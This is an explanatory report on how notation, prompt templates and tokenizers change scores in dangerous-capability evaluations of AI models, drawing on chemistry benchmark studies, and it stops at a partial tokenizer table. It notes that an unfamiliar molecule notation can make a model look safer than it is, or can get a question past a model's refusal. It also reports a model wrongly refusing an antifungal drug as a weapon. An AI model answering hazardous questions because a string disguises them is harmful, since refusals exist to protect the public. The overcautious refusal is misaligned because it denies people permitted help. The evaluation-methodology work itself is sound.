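# Reporting tokenizer and input-format details in dangerous-capability evaluation results

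## What a model receives when it is tested for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, here by biological, chemical or cyber means. Most consist of items (single questions or tasks) and produce a score, usually the share of items the model got right. The score depends not only on the model but also on how the evaluator wrote each item, what wording surrounded it, and how software split the resulting text into the units the model processes. Developers rarely publish those details, so a reader who sees 50% for one company's model and 45% for another's often cannot tell whether the gap comes from the models or only from the inputs.

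*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three methods of testing for misuse: automated tests; red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model; and human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Input details matter most in automated tests, because software sends a fixed set of items and nobody rephrases a question that the model misread. Three public examples are LAB-Bench, which has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research; WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber security; and Cybench, a set of cyber tasks. The same paper counts reproducibility among the strengths of automated tests, but a second evaluator can reproduce a test only if they can rebuild the input.

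Developers run many of these tests on their own models and publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Meta did so in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers chemical and biological risks. Outside researchers also run tests, sometimes using the same set on many developers' models, as in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Government institutes also run tests. The proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) forecast that they would test the next models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, share the results with partners at least confidentially, and probably publish them with some details removed.

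Two developers can take the same item from the same public test and still send their models rather different inputs, which may make their results harder to compare than they look. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes one that names such tests as preliminary checks, including LAB-Bench, WMDP's biology questions and Cybench.

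### One item from question to score

A harmless example of a test question is "How many carboxylic acid groups does a molecule of glutamic acid contain?" Glutamic acid is an amino acid common in food, a carboxylic acid group is a particular arrangement of one carbon, two oxygen and one hydrogen atom, and the answer is two. The test's writer chooses this technical content. Outsiders can read it if the test is public, but not if it belongs to a private test such as Meta's evaluations, which target workflows that map directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them.

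The item's author must then pick a notation, the system in which the technical content is written. The molecule could appear as "L-glutamic acid", or under its systematic name, (2S)-2-aminopentanedioic acid, which follows the rules of the chemists' union IUPAC. Or it could appear in SMILES, a notation that spells a molecule as one line of characters:

`N[C@@H](CCC(=O)O)C(=O)O`

Letters stand for atoms, the equals sign for a double bond, and round brackets enclose side branches. The two @ signs show which of two mirror-image forms the molecule has. One molecule can have several valid SMILES strings (Liao, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *From Words to Molecules*). For example, writing each acid group as `C(O)=O` instead of `C(=O)O` gives a different string for the same glutamic acid. The test author could also use a different medium, such as a drawing or a data file. Readers can see these choices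 if they open a public test, but not if they have only the final score. Researchers have measured how much the choice of notation changes scores.

The evaluator chooses a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout that surround the item, such as "Answer the following chemistry question with one whole number". *The Tokenization Bottleneck* (Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) includes a template that gives the model the role of a chemistry assistant, shows solved examples, and requires the answer between two tags so that a program can find it. A model that omits the tags may lose the point even if its answer is right. Outsiders can see the template only if the evaluator publishes it.

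The model's developer defines the next layer, the chat template, which is the set of model-specific markers that separate system, user and assistant text. OpenAI has published the whole format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message consists of an opening marker, the sender's role, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. A system message comes before the question and contains a sentence on the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the current date and a reasoning effort of low, medium or high. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without this format.

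When an evaluator uses gpt-oss through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, the company hosting the model applies the template. OpenAI published *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* partly so that developers could check whether a host does this correctly. Outsiders can read the gpt-oss template but may still be unsure whether their test items passed through it intact. Developers of closed models disclose less. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Token counting* noted that its counts may include tokens the company adds automatically, but did not explain what those tokens are.

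The input format consists of the notation, prompt template, chat template and medium. These determine the text, which the tokenizer then splits into units called tokens. The tokenizer is a program that the model's developer also supplies, and the model receives the sequence of tokens it produces.

The model then generates tokens, which the tokenizer turns back into text. The evaluator must also decide how much reasoning to allow, which tools to provide, and what token budget to set, which is the limit on how many tokens the model may read or write. Adjusting prompts, settings and tools so that a test shows what a model can do is called elicitation. Finally, the harness, the software that sends the items and collects the answers, applies a scoring rule. A rule that accepts only "2" will mark "two" wrong. Outsiders can catch such errors if the evaluator releases the harness and the answers,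 but rarely otherwise.

### How text becomes tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of whole numbers rather than letters. Each number identifies a token, an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Tokens range from single characters to word fragments and entire words. Llama 3, an open-weight model family from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Text needs fewer tokens when it matches longer entries. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token for ordinary English.

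A common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to splitting words. The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Their sample code uses a miniature text in which "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2, "newest" 6 and "widest" 3. With a dot for the end of a word, the first three merges are these:

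| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | "newest" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n, e, w, es, t, · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n, e, w, est, · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n, e, w, est· |

Six of the nine occurrences come from "newest" and three from "widest". In the first round, "s + t" and "t + ·" also occur nine times, and the code takes the pair it counted first. The vocabulary has grown from 11 symbols (ten letters and the dot) to 14. To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the merges in the same order, so "lowest", which never occurred in the text, becomes l, o, w, est·.

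Now suppose "lower" had occurred 20 times instead of 2. The first three merges become w + e, l + o and lo + we, and "lowest" splits into lowe, s, t and the dot. The same algorithm again produces four tokens, but the two splits have no token in common.

Developers' tokenizers differ for this reason too, on a much larger scale. Liquid AI, a model developer, describes a byte-pair tokenizer as an ordered list of merge rules, and the list depends on the text that produced it and on when the developer stopped adding rules. Tokenizers also differ in other design choices, such as how they treat spaces and non-English characters. Even one company's tokenizers can differ. The current version of OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to its public tokenizer library, shows the word "tiktoken" split into t, ikt and oken, while an older copy shows t, ik and token. The sample sentence, "tiktoken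 is great!", is six tokens in both.

Anyone can run OpenAI's library or the Llama 3 tokenizer on a piece of text and see where it is split into tokens. The library doesn't handle images or files, but OpenAI's *Counting tokens* describes a service that returns the exact number of tokens a model will receive. Anthropic's counting service for Claude models also returns only a total, and different splits can have the same total, as with "tiktoken".

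Outsiders can use token totals to detect a tokenizer change and measure its size, but not to learn where the new tokenizer splits the text. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that an updated tokenizer turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* presents a tool that sends one text to the token-counting service under several Claude models and compares the totals. As far as Willison could tell, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change tokenizer.

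The glutamic acid string shows how far apart two splits can be. Kalamkar and colleagues took the Llama 3 vocabulary and added almost 18,000 entries, most of them fragments of SMILES that they found by repeatedly merging frequent pairs in chemical data. They printed both splits:

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16 | `N` `[C` `@@` `H` `](` `CCC` `(=` `O` `)` `O` `)` `C` `(=` `O` `)` `O` |
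| Llama 3 with chemistry entries | 3 | `N[C@@H](C` `CC(=O)O)` `C(=O)O` |

The 23-character string averages about 1.4 characters per token under the original tokenizer and 7.7 under the extended one. The example is fairly typical. Across all the SMILES strings in their data, the median length fell from 41 tokens to 10 after the extension.

The positions of the token boundaries are at least as interesting as their number. The test question asks for the number of acid groups, and the string contains two, each written as `C(=O)O`. Both tokenizers split one group differently from the other, even though the two are identical. Under Llama 3's tokenizer, the carbon of one group is part of the token `CCC`, while the carbon of the other is its own token, `C`. Under the extended tokenizer, one group is a single token, and the other shares a token with a neighbouring carbon and a bracket. The letters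 are also ambiguous. Liao and colleagues note that "C" can mean carbon in a molecule, cysteine in a protein sequence, or just the letter.

A model with the original tokenizer doesn't necessarily do badly on the item, because a model can learn in training that different token sequences mean the same thing. Only an experiment can show whether it has. Kalamkar and colleagues ran one in which they both extended the model's vocabulary and retrained it. The split does show that two models given the same 23 characters can receive inputs of very different length and shape.

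### When a format changes the comparison

In a hypothetical example, Model A and Model B take a chemistry test that identifies molecules by name. The evaluator then replaces each name with a SMILES string.

| Items | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | 50% | 45% | A, by 5 points |
| SMILES, if both models lose 10 points | 40% | 35% | A, by 5 points |
| SMILES, if only Model A loses 10 points | 40% | 45% | B, by 5 points |

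If a change of input format lowers both models' scores by 10 points, the effect is uniform and their ranking stays the same. If only Model A's score drops by 10 points, there is a model-by-format interaction, meaning the change of format affects one model's score more than the other's. The size of the interaction is the change in A's score minus the change in B's, which is 0 in the first case and −10 points in the second.

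If Model A's developer reports 40% using SMILES and Model B's developer reports 45% using chemical names, readers can't tell from those scores whether the format affects both models equally. If they know the formats, and know that SMILES lowers every model's score by 10 points, they can add 10 points to A's score and find that A leads by 5. An interaction, where the effect of the format differs between models, matters more for comparing them because there is no general correction to apply. Someone has to test both models in the same format, and even then, which model scores higher depends on the format used.

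An effect that is the same for every model can still matter when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets a threshold of 41.3% for troubleshooting biological protocols, based on how human experts performed. If switching from names to SMILES lowered both scores by 10 points, Models A and B would go from above that threshold to below it. Because low scores on dangerous-capability evaluations suggest safety, a format that models handle badly makes them look safer than they are.

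Interactions are likely in practice. Switching from names to SMILES lengthens the input by different amounts under different tokenizers, and some developers will have trained on far more SMILES than others. Prompt templates can also cause interactions. Anthropic told users of Opus 4.7 that prompts written for earlier models may produce unexpected results because the new model takes instructions more literally, and advised them to re-tune their prompts and harnesses. An evaluator who kept the old template for consistency might therefore disadvantage the newer model. On a short test, a gap of a few points can also be due to chance, so anyone who claims to have found an interaction needs to support the claim with a statistical test.

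## The same content in different notations

A language model may do much better on one version of a chemistry question than on another, even when both mean the same thing to a chemist. Four groups of researchers measured this by writing the molecules in test questions in different ways. They all used general science benchmarks rather than dangerous-capability evaluations, so their results show how much notation can change a score but are only indirect evidence of how much it changes the scores in model reports.

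### Toluene in six notations

Toluene, a common paint solvent, is a ring of six carbon atoms with a seventh carbon attached. The table shows it in six notations. CML and MolJSON take up many lines, so the table gives only one atom and one bond for each.

| Notation | Toluene | Visible in the text | Left for the reader to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUPAC name | methylbenzene | The named parts: a methyl group on a benzene ring | Individual atoms and bonds |
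| SMILES | `Cc1ccccc1` | The carbon atoms, in the order of a walk through the molecule | Hydrogens, and the bond that closes the ring |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C7H8/c1-7-5-3-2-4-6-7/h2-6H,1H3` | The formula, the connections and the hydrogens | Double bonds and named groups |
| SELFIES | `[C][C][=C][C][=C][C][=C][Ring1][=Branch1]` | The carbon atoms and double bonds, in the order of a walk | Hydrogens, and the bond that closes the ring |
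| CML | `<atom id="a1" elementType="C" hydrogenCount="3"/>` `<bond atomRefs2="a1 a2" order="1"/>` | Every atom with its hydrogens, and every bond | Rings and named groups |
| MolJSON | `{"id":"C1","element":"C"}` `{"source":"C1","target":"C2","order":1}` | Every atom and every bond | Hydrogens, rings and named groups |

In the SMILES string, lower-case letters mark the carbons of a benzene-type ring, and the digit 1 appears after the two atoms that join to close it. InChI numbers the atoms and lists the path through them, which here runs from atom 1 to 7, 5, 3, 2, 4, 6 and back to 7. SELFIES is harder to read. The string ends in `[=Branch1]` even though toluene has no branch. After `[Ring1]`, that symbol stands for the number 4, which means the ring closes on the atom five places back. Rules like this ensure that any sequence of SELFIES symbols decodes to a valid molecule.

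CML (an older web format) and MolJSON list the atoms and bonds one by one, so the reader doesn't have to follow a path. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026, *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*) designed MolJSON, the newest of the six, specifically for language models.

An evaluator who uses SMILES still has to choose among a molecule's valid spellings. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MOLECULARIQ*, randomly varied the spelling from molecule to molecule in a benchmark of 5,111 questions. They reason that a model that understands the structure should do equally well with any valid spelling, so worse performance on unusual spellings suggests that it has memorised the usual ones.

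A change of notation can also change what a question tests. Aspirin's InChI string begins with its formula, C9H8O4, so a model can answer "How many carbon atoms does aspirin have?" by copying a number, but with SMILES it has to count. The same happens with the question about glutamic acid. The systematic name ends in "dioic acid", which means that the molecule has two carboxylic acid groups. A model that sees the name needs to know what that ending means, whereas with the SMILES string it needs to find both groups.

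### Different tasks favour different notations

In the broadest comparison, *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) tested 16 models on eight tasks in nine notations: the six above, two other forms of SMILES, and DeepSMILES, a variant with simpler brackets. The 16 include two Qwen3 models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. In questions about a given molecule, the researchers kept the prompt wording fixed and changed only the string. The counting and property questions all used the same 200 molecules, each with at least two rings, because very simple molecules might be easy in every notation.

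For each model and task, they found the notation with the highest score and used a statistical test to see which others were indistinguishable from it. The table gives some of the results, with ties counted for every notation involved.

| Task | Most successful notations | Models for which they were best or tied, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the atoms of one element | InChI; CML and MolJSON | 12; 9 each |
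| Find functional groups (such as esters) | CML | 9 |
| Count hydrogen-bond donors | CML | 13 |
| Decide whether two strings show the same molecule | CML; MolJSON | 14; 13 |
| Recognise charged and uncharged forms of a molecule | Two forms of SMILES | 12 each |
| Match a molecule to a description | IUPAC names | 16 |

Across all tasks, CML had 81 wins or ties, MolJSON 75, InChI 72, standard SMILES 66, IUPAC names 64 and SELFIES only 13. The paper's text gives a total of 128 model-task combinations, but its table covers 176 because it splits molecular property estimation into four tasks.

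Much of this pattern follows from the information each notation includes. Models did well at counting atoms with InChI because it contains the formula. The descriptions in the matching task often include fragments of systematic names, which helps a model given IUPAC names. Hydrogen-bond donors are, roughly, nitrogen and oxygen atoms that carry a hydrogen. The CML files include the number of hydrogens on each atom and the MolJSON files do not, which is probably why GPT-5.4 Mini counted donors correctly for 98% of molecules in CML but only 79.5% in MolJSON. Its score with SMILES was 81%.

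Familiarity with a notation seems to matter less than one might expect. SMILES is widespread in chemical databases, while MolJSON appeared in April 2026, after every model in the study had been released, and still came second.

Runcie and colleagues tested fewer models on many more questions. They ran GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on up to 78,045 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a subset. They took the molecules from recent additions to PubChem, a public database, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. One task was to count the bonds on the shortest path between two halogen atoms, such as fluorine and chlorine. This requires a model to trace the molecule's structure but takes hardly any knowledge of chemistry. In another task, the model had to write a molecule that met a list of conditions, such as ones on its rings and the distances between its halogen atoms.

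| GPT-5, share correct | MolJSON | SMILES | IUPAC name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: shortest path (2,919 molecules) | 98.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Writing: molecule that meets conditions (494 sets) | 95.3% | 64.0% | 76.3% |

GPT-5 did better with SMILES than with IUPAC names when reading molecules, but worse when writing them. It read IUPAC names poorly mostly because of fused rings, which share a side. The names of these ring systems follow special rules, and GPT-5 often failed to reconstruct the structure from them.

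The writing result may make MolJSON look slightly better than it is. The researchers supplied the full MolJSON schema and forced the model's output to fit it, whereas a SMILES string or a name only had to fit into a text field. The model could therefore return a malformed SMILES string but not a malformed MolJSON file. This doesn't affect the shortest-path questions, in which the model only read the notation.

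MolJSON was the best notation for every model in the study. It may soon be overtaken, because chemists are still inventing notations for language models. *LAUGHS*, by Nam, Sun and Jung, describes one that breaks a molecule into named parts and arranges them in something close to a sentence. This notation matched IUPAC names at explaining properties, and when the task was to edit one site of a molecule, 91.4% of the valid outputs were exactly right.

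### Rankings that change with the notation

If one notation is best for every model, it is tempting to conclude that notation cannot affect their ranking. But models that agree on the best notation can still lose different amounts when an evaluator uses another one. The atom-counting results from Raja and colleagues show this clearly:

| Share of 200 molecules correct | GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | Phi-4 |
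|---|---|---|---|---|
| InChI | 100% | 100% | 94.5% | 100% |
| MolJSON | 100% | 99.5% | 83.0% | 92.5% |
| CML | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 72.0% |
| IUPAC name | 91.0% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 51.5% |
| SMILES | 81.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% | 42.5% |
| SELFIES | 40.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 25.5% |

GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both did best with InChI and worst with SELFIES. GPT-5.4 Mini led by 15.5 points with IUPAC names and trailed by 12 points with SELFIES, and the two models were level when given InChI. An evaluator who used only one notation could report any of these three results without making a mistake.

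The contrast between Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 is larger still. Qwen3-4B leads by 31.5 points with SMILES but trails by 9.5 with MolJSON. The model-by-format interaction is therefore 41 points, about seven times its standard error, assuming the four scores are independent. A table of 16 models and nine notations will contain a few reversals due to chance, but chance is a poor explanation for one this large.

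Other reversals are much less certain. *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs* (Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) compared four models released in 2024 on five prediction tasks, with molecules written in SMILES, DeepSMILES, SELFIES, InChI and IUPAC names. One task was to predict whether a molecule blocks an enzyme that researchers target in Alzheimer's disease. The scores below come from prompts without solved examples. Guessing would score 50, and a perfect score is 100.

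| Enzyme task | SMILES | InChI | IUPAC name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.1 | 49.7 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 58.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.1 | 57.9 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 54.1 |

Here the best notation differs by model. Gemini is first with IUPAC names and last with InChI, and a different model leads in each column. But the test had only 152 molecules and several scores are close to guessing, so some of these differences could easily be noise. The researchers pooled the results of all models and tasks for their significance test. It supports their general conclusion that InChI and IUPAC names worked better than SMILES when the prompt contained no solved examples, but it can't show that the best notation differs by model.

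The results changed again when the prompt included five solved examples. All four models then scored between 73.1 and 80.1 on the enzyme task with IUPAC names. Across all tasks, IUPAC names still had a significant advantage over SMILES, but InChI no longer did. The effect of notation measured with one prompt may therefore be much weaker or stronger with another.

*ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including some from 2026, and concluded that changing the notation changes the models' ranking. On some tasks, it asked the same 100 questions with SMILES and with IUPAC names, using four prompt wordings for each notation. Using names instead of SMILES raised the score of Kale-Chem, a chemistry model, by 27.3 points on deciding whether two strings described the same molecule. It raised Mistral's score by 16.3 points on counting rings and lowered Llama 2's by 13.3 points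 on judging chemical similarity. These selected examples come from three different tasks, so they don't show two models changing places on the same task.

Their chemical-reaction tasks provide more direct examples of changed rankings, but more than the notation changed. ChemR, another chemistry model, was among the best at predicting reactions in SMILES but fell well behind when the questions used molecular formulas. The two sets of questions came from different sources, and Inae and colleagues scored them by different measures. A formula also contains less information, since it gives the number of atoms but not how they connect. ChemR's weaker results may be due to the missing bond information, the new questions or the notation.

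*ChemDIRT* also limited most models' answers to 128 tokens, and those of models with visible reasoning to 256. Claude Sonnet 5 counted carbon atoms correctly only 13% of the time under this limit. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, got 76.5% of atom counts right from SMILES when Raja and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. The two tests used different molecules, but the size of the difference suggests that the short limit kept capable models from working out their answers. If so, the gaps between notations in *ChemDIRT* may be larger or smaller than they would be with a higher limit.

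### Specialised models and reasoning models

Further training on chemistry can make a model more dependent on one notation. ChemDFM-R is a version of the general model Qwen2.5-14B that its developers trained on chemical texts and molecules. When Raja and colleagues asked both models to match molecules in SMILES to descriptions, the original got 27% right and ChemDFM-R got 80%. But ChemDFM-R produced no valid molecules when it had to write them in CML, MolJSON or InChI. A related model, ChemDFM-v2.0, was 27.5% accurate at counting atoms from InChI, compared with 89.5% for the original.

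A specialised model can therefore score above or below a general one depending on the notation the evaluator uses. One task was to estimate LogP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its ranking of the molecules and the correct ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. With SMILES, ChemDFM-R, the specialised model, scored 0.84 and Phi-4, a general model, scored 0.66. With MolJSON, their scores fell to 0.19 and 0.61.

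This matters for hazard testing because a developer might well test a model it has trained further on biology or chemistry. Testing in an unfamiliar notation could make that model look weaker than the general model it came from, even if it is more capable in the notation its users would choose.

Specialisation doesn't guarantee a good result with SMILES either. Ether0, a chemistry model based on Mistral Small, did worse than Mistral Small itself on almost every task in the same study. The benchmark paper *CHEMSETS* similarly reports that recent open-weight general reasoning models outperformed chemistry specialists, which did poorly outside the tasks they had trained on. It also warns that scores in this field depend heavily on answer formatting and generation settings, so the specialists may have failed some tasks because their answers weren't in the expected form.

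Reasoning can narrow the gap between notations, because a model that writes out its steps can rebuild the molecule before it answers. Phi-4 counted atoms correctly for 42.5% of molecules in SMILES, and Phi-4-Reasoning for 71.5%. Both got every molecule right with InChI, so the gap fell from 57.5 to 28.5 points. Turning reasoning on made little difference for the Qwen3 models, perhaps because almost all of the prompts already told the models to reason step by step. On one task, OLMo's reasoning version did worse than its ordinary version with every form of SMILES.

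Rebuilding the molecule also takes tokens. Runcie and colleagues found that in the shortest-path task, GPT-5 wrote an average of 1,854 tokens per question in SMILES and 1,021 for the same questions in MolJSON. A tight token budget would therefore hurt performance more on the SMILES version.

### Images, proteins and program code

An evaluator can also show a molecule as a drawing. Inae and colleagues gave drawings to six models that accept images and asked for the SMILES string. Claude Sonnet 5 got 63.3% exactly right, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 30.0%, GPT-5.6 Luna 12.2% and Gemma 3 none. If an evaluator replaced the text in a chemistry test with drawings, these models' scores would probably fall by very different amounts, because Claude Sonnet 5 could often read the whole molecule while Gemma 3 could read little of it. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't compare the models' scores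 on the same chemistry questions with text and with drawings.

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories using both text and images, so a model's score depends on how well it reads images as well as on what it knows about virology. Comparing one developer's result on the whole test with another's on only the questions that make sense without images would not solve this, because the two results would cover different questions. A fair test of how the format affects scores needs two versions of each question, one with the image and one with a text description that contains the same information. Such a description is hard to write because an expert describing a photograph of a failed experiment may hint at the answer through what they choose to mention.

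Biology questions raise the same problem even without images. Human insulin can appear under its name, under its accession number in the protein database UniProt (P01308), or as a sequence of 110 letters that begins MALWMRLLPL. The name lets a model recall what it has read about insulin. The accession number is an arbitrary label that helps only if the model has memorised it or can look it up. Only the sequence contains the protein's structure, but a model has to recognise it before it can use any general knowledge about insulin. LAB-Bench has separate groups of questions on figures, tables and DNA sequences, but comparing a model's scores across these groups doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the questions also differ.

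In cyber tests, the technical content is often a program. A harmless one-line function that adds two numbers looks like this in four forms:

| Form | The function |
|---|---|
| Source code in C | `int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }` |
| Decompiled code | `int sub_401000(int a1, int a2) { return a1 + a2; }` |
| Assembly | `lea eax, [rdi+rsi]` then `ret` |
| Hexadecimal | `8D 04 37 C3` |

The second row drops the programmer's names, the third drops the notation for addition, and the fourth drops everything a person could read without a manual. Each step removes information and makes the rest harder to read, so a lower score on the hexadecimal version would have two causes. An evaluator could separate them by first removing only the names from the source code and measuring how much the model's score falls.

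The four notation experiments varied how molecules were written, but not how proteins or programs were, so their effect sizes don't carry over to biological or cyber tests. The same mechanism could well affect those tests too, since a model will have seen far more source code than hexadecimal in training, but measuring how much it matters would require testing the same proteins or programs in several forms.

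### If a model can convert the notation itself

Notation may hardly matter once a model can use software. Free programs convert between most chemical notations in a fraction of a second. RDKit, for example, reads and writes SMILES, and OPSIN turns IUPAC names into structures. The researchers in these studies used such tools to prepare their questions and check the answers. A model with access to RDKit and OPSIN could convert every molecule to the notation it handles best, or it might skip the conversion and have the software count the atoms. Bartmann and colleagues acknowledge that chemistry software can trivially solve every task in their benchmark.

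For such tasks the objection is right, and a model that uses the software well should score about the same in every notation. But tests differ in whether they allow tools. Runcie and colleagues switched them off. Cybench lets a model run commands on a Linux machine, where it can use a disassembler to turn hexadecimal into assembly. Evaluators can run WMDP and LAB-Bench with or without tools. If one developer allows tools and another doesn't, an awkward notation lowers only the second developer's score.

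Without tools, even strong models are poor at converting between IUPAC names and SMILES strings. GPT-5 turned names into the correct SMILES string 43.7% of the time, and SMILES into a correct name 43.5% of the time. It converted SMILES into MolJSON correctly 92.3% of the time, which suggests that it usually understood the SMILES string and had more trouble with the strict rules for writing SMILES and IUPAC names. A model that only has to read a notation may therefore do better than its conversion scores indicate.

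Small models do far worse. In *MolReps*, Deng and Morris (2026) had a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 convert molecules between notations, and only 4.01% of its valid answers showed the right molecule. They then trained it on thousands of conversions of 200 molecules. On new conversions of those molecules, the share of valid answers that were correct rose to 75.13%, but on molecules the model hadn't seen, that share fell slightly, from 3.86% to 3.09%. The share of answers that were valid rose from 20.35% to 58.12% on the unseen molecules. The model had learned to write well-formed strings, and had probably memorised many of the training molecules, but it had not learned to convert between notations.

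Tools don't remove every obstacle either. A model may fail to use them, or may make a mistake when copying a long string into them. Some conversions have no exact method. When Baker and colleagues translated their molecules from SMILES into IUPAC names, PubChem couldn't supply some of the names, so they used a neural network for those. A program that reads chemical drawings can misread them. A decompiler can't recover a programmer's original names and comments if the compiled file doesn't contain them, and software can't look up an accession number without the database.

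With the free converters, anyone who wants help from a model can first convert a molecule to a notation that the model reads well. If a model fails a question in SELFIES that it would have answered in CML, the failure is therefore poor evidence of how much it could help that person. Evaluators measuring what a model can do should either provide the converters or try more than one notation.

### From chemistry benchmarks to hazard tests

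Most of the tasks in these experiments are narrow. Counting atoms or tracing a path between two of them isolates the effect of notation, but neither task is dangerous or resembles a typical question about laboratory work. A question about why an experiment failed may be written entirely in ordinary prose, with common names for the materials, so there is no notation to vary.

The effect of a notation change on a whole test depends on how many of its items contain the affected notation. Suppose the change lowers a model's score by 30 points on items that show a molecule as a string. If one item in ten is of this kind, the total score falls by 3 points, which could still matter for a model close to a threshold but is much less than the gaps in the atom-counting table. If half the items are of this kind, the total falls by 15 points. Readers can't do this calculation for a private test unless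 the developer publishes how many items of each kind it has.

General chemistry questions rarely trigger refusals, but dangerous-capability evaluations cover subjects that developers train models to avoid, and a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. Raja and colleagues found one by accident when Ether0 mistook pneumocandin, an antifungal drug, for a chemical weapon and declined to answer. A model might refuse a question that names a substance but answer the same question when the substance is given only as a string, because it doesn't recognise the string. The notation would then raise the model's score for a reason unrelated to chemistry. These experiments weren't designed to measure that effect, and an evaluator would have to record refusals separately from wrong answers to do so.

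## The same text split by different tokenizers

Rewriting a molecule in another notation changes both the characters and the tokens, so the notation experiments can't show which change affected the score. To test the tokenizer alone, researchers have to keep the text fixed and change only how it is split into tokens.

General-purpose tokenizers are reversible, so both splits of the glutamic acid string, Llama 3's and the extended version's, decode to the same characters. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that giving a string its own vocabulary entry would not change the probability a perfect language model assigns to it. Real models are imperfect, and the tokenizer can affect their scores through what they have failed to learn.

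### Separating the tokenizer from everything else

Suppose Llama 3 and Qwen 3 get different scores on the same SMILES questions. Their tokenizers differ, but so do their training data and the length of their training. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair as an example of a comparison that can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Tokenizer and training data may also be correlated. A developer who collects a lot of chemistry text may produce a model that handles SMILES well and, if the vocabulary is built from the same text, a tokenizer with longer SMILES fragments.

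Researchers have several ways around this, each with a cost:

| Design | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train new models that differ only in their tokenizer | Architecture and training recipe | Expensive, so the models are small |
| Give an existing model a new vocabulary and retrain it | The original model and the retraining text | Adds parameters and changes the length of every training example |
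| Feed one model a non-standard split | The text and the whole model | The model never saw such splits in training |
| Insert separators to force a different split | The model and its tokenizer | The text changes too |

Separators are useful for closed models because an evaluator who can send only text can't directly control the tokens. The word "Hello" in hexadecimal is `48656c6c6f`, with two characters per byte. Llama 3's tokenizer groups up to three digits together and separates digits from letters, so it splits the string into `486`, `56`, `c`, `6`, `c`, `6`, `f`. The first token contains one whole byte and half of the next. If the evaluator writes `48 65 6c 6c 6f` instead, no token crosses from one byte into another. But a better score on the spaced version could have other causes, since the spaces also show where each byte ends and the model may have seen more hexadecimal in that form.

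Lesci and colleagues found a way to study the tokenizer's effect within a single trained model. Byte-pair encoding adds entries to the vocabulary one at a time until it reaches an arbitrary size chosen by the developer, such as 32,000. Strings just inside the cutoff should be similar to those just outside it, so the researchers compared the probabilities that trained models gave to each group. Having its own token made a string about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters, and as much as 17 times as probable in a small model. The effect grew during training, so further training doesn't necessarily remove it. This is good evidence that tokenization changes what a model predicts, but string probabilities are only indirect evidence about test scores.

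### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues measured something closer to test scores. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training text, but gave each a different existing tokenizer, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. They asked simple questions that most of the models could answer, then asked the same questions in different forms, such as scientific notation and diagrams, LaTeX (a typesetting code for formulas) or decorative Unicode letters.

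The table shows what share of its original score each model lost. A model that started at 80% would fall to 72% if it lost 0.10 of its score, and to about 46% if it lost 0.43.

| Tokenizer | Scientific notation and diagrams | LaTeX | Decorative letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| XGLM | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
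| Llama 3.2 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Tekken | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

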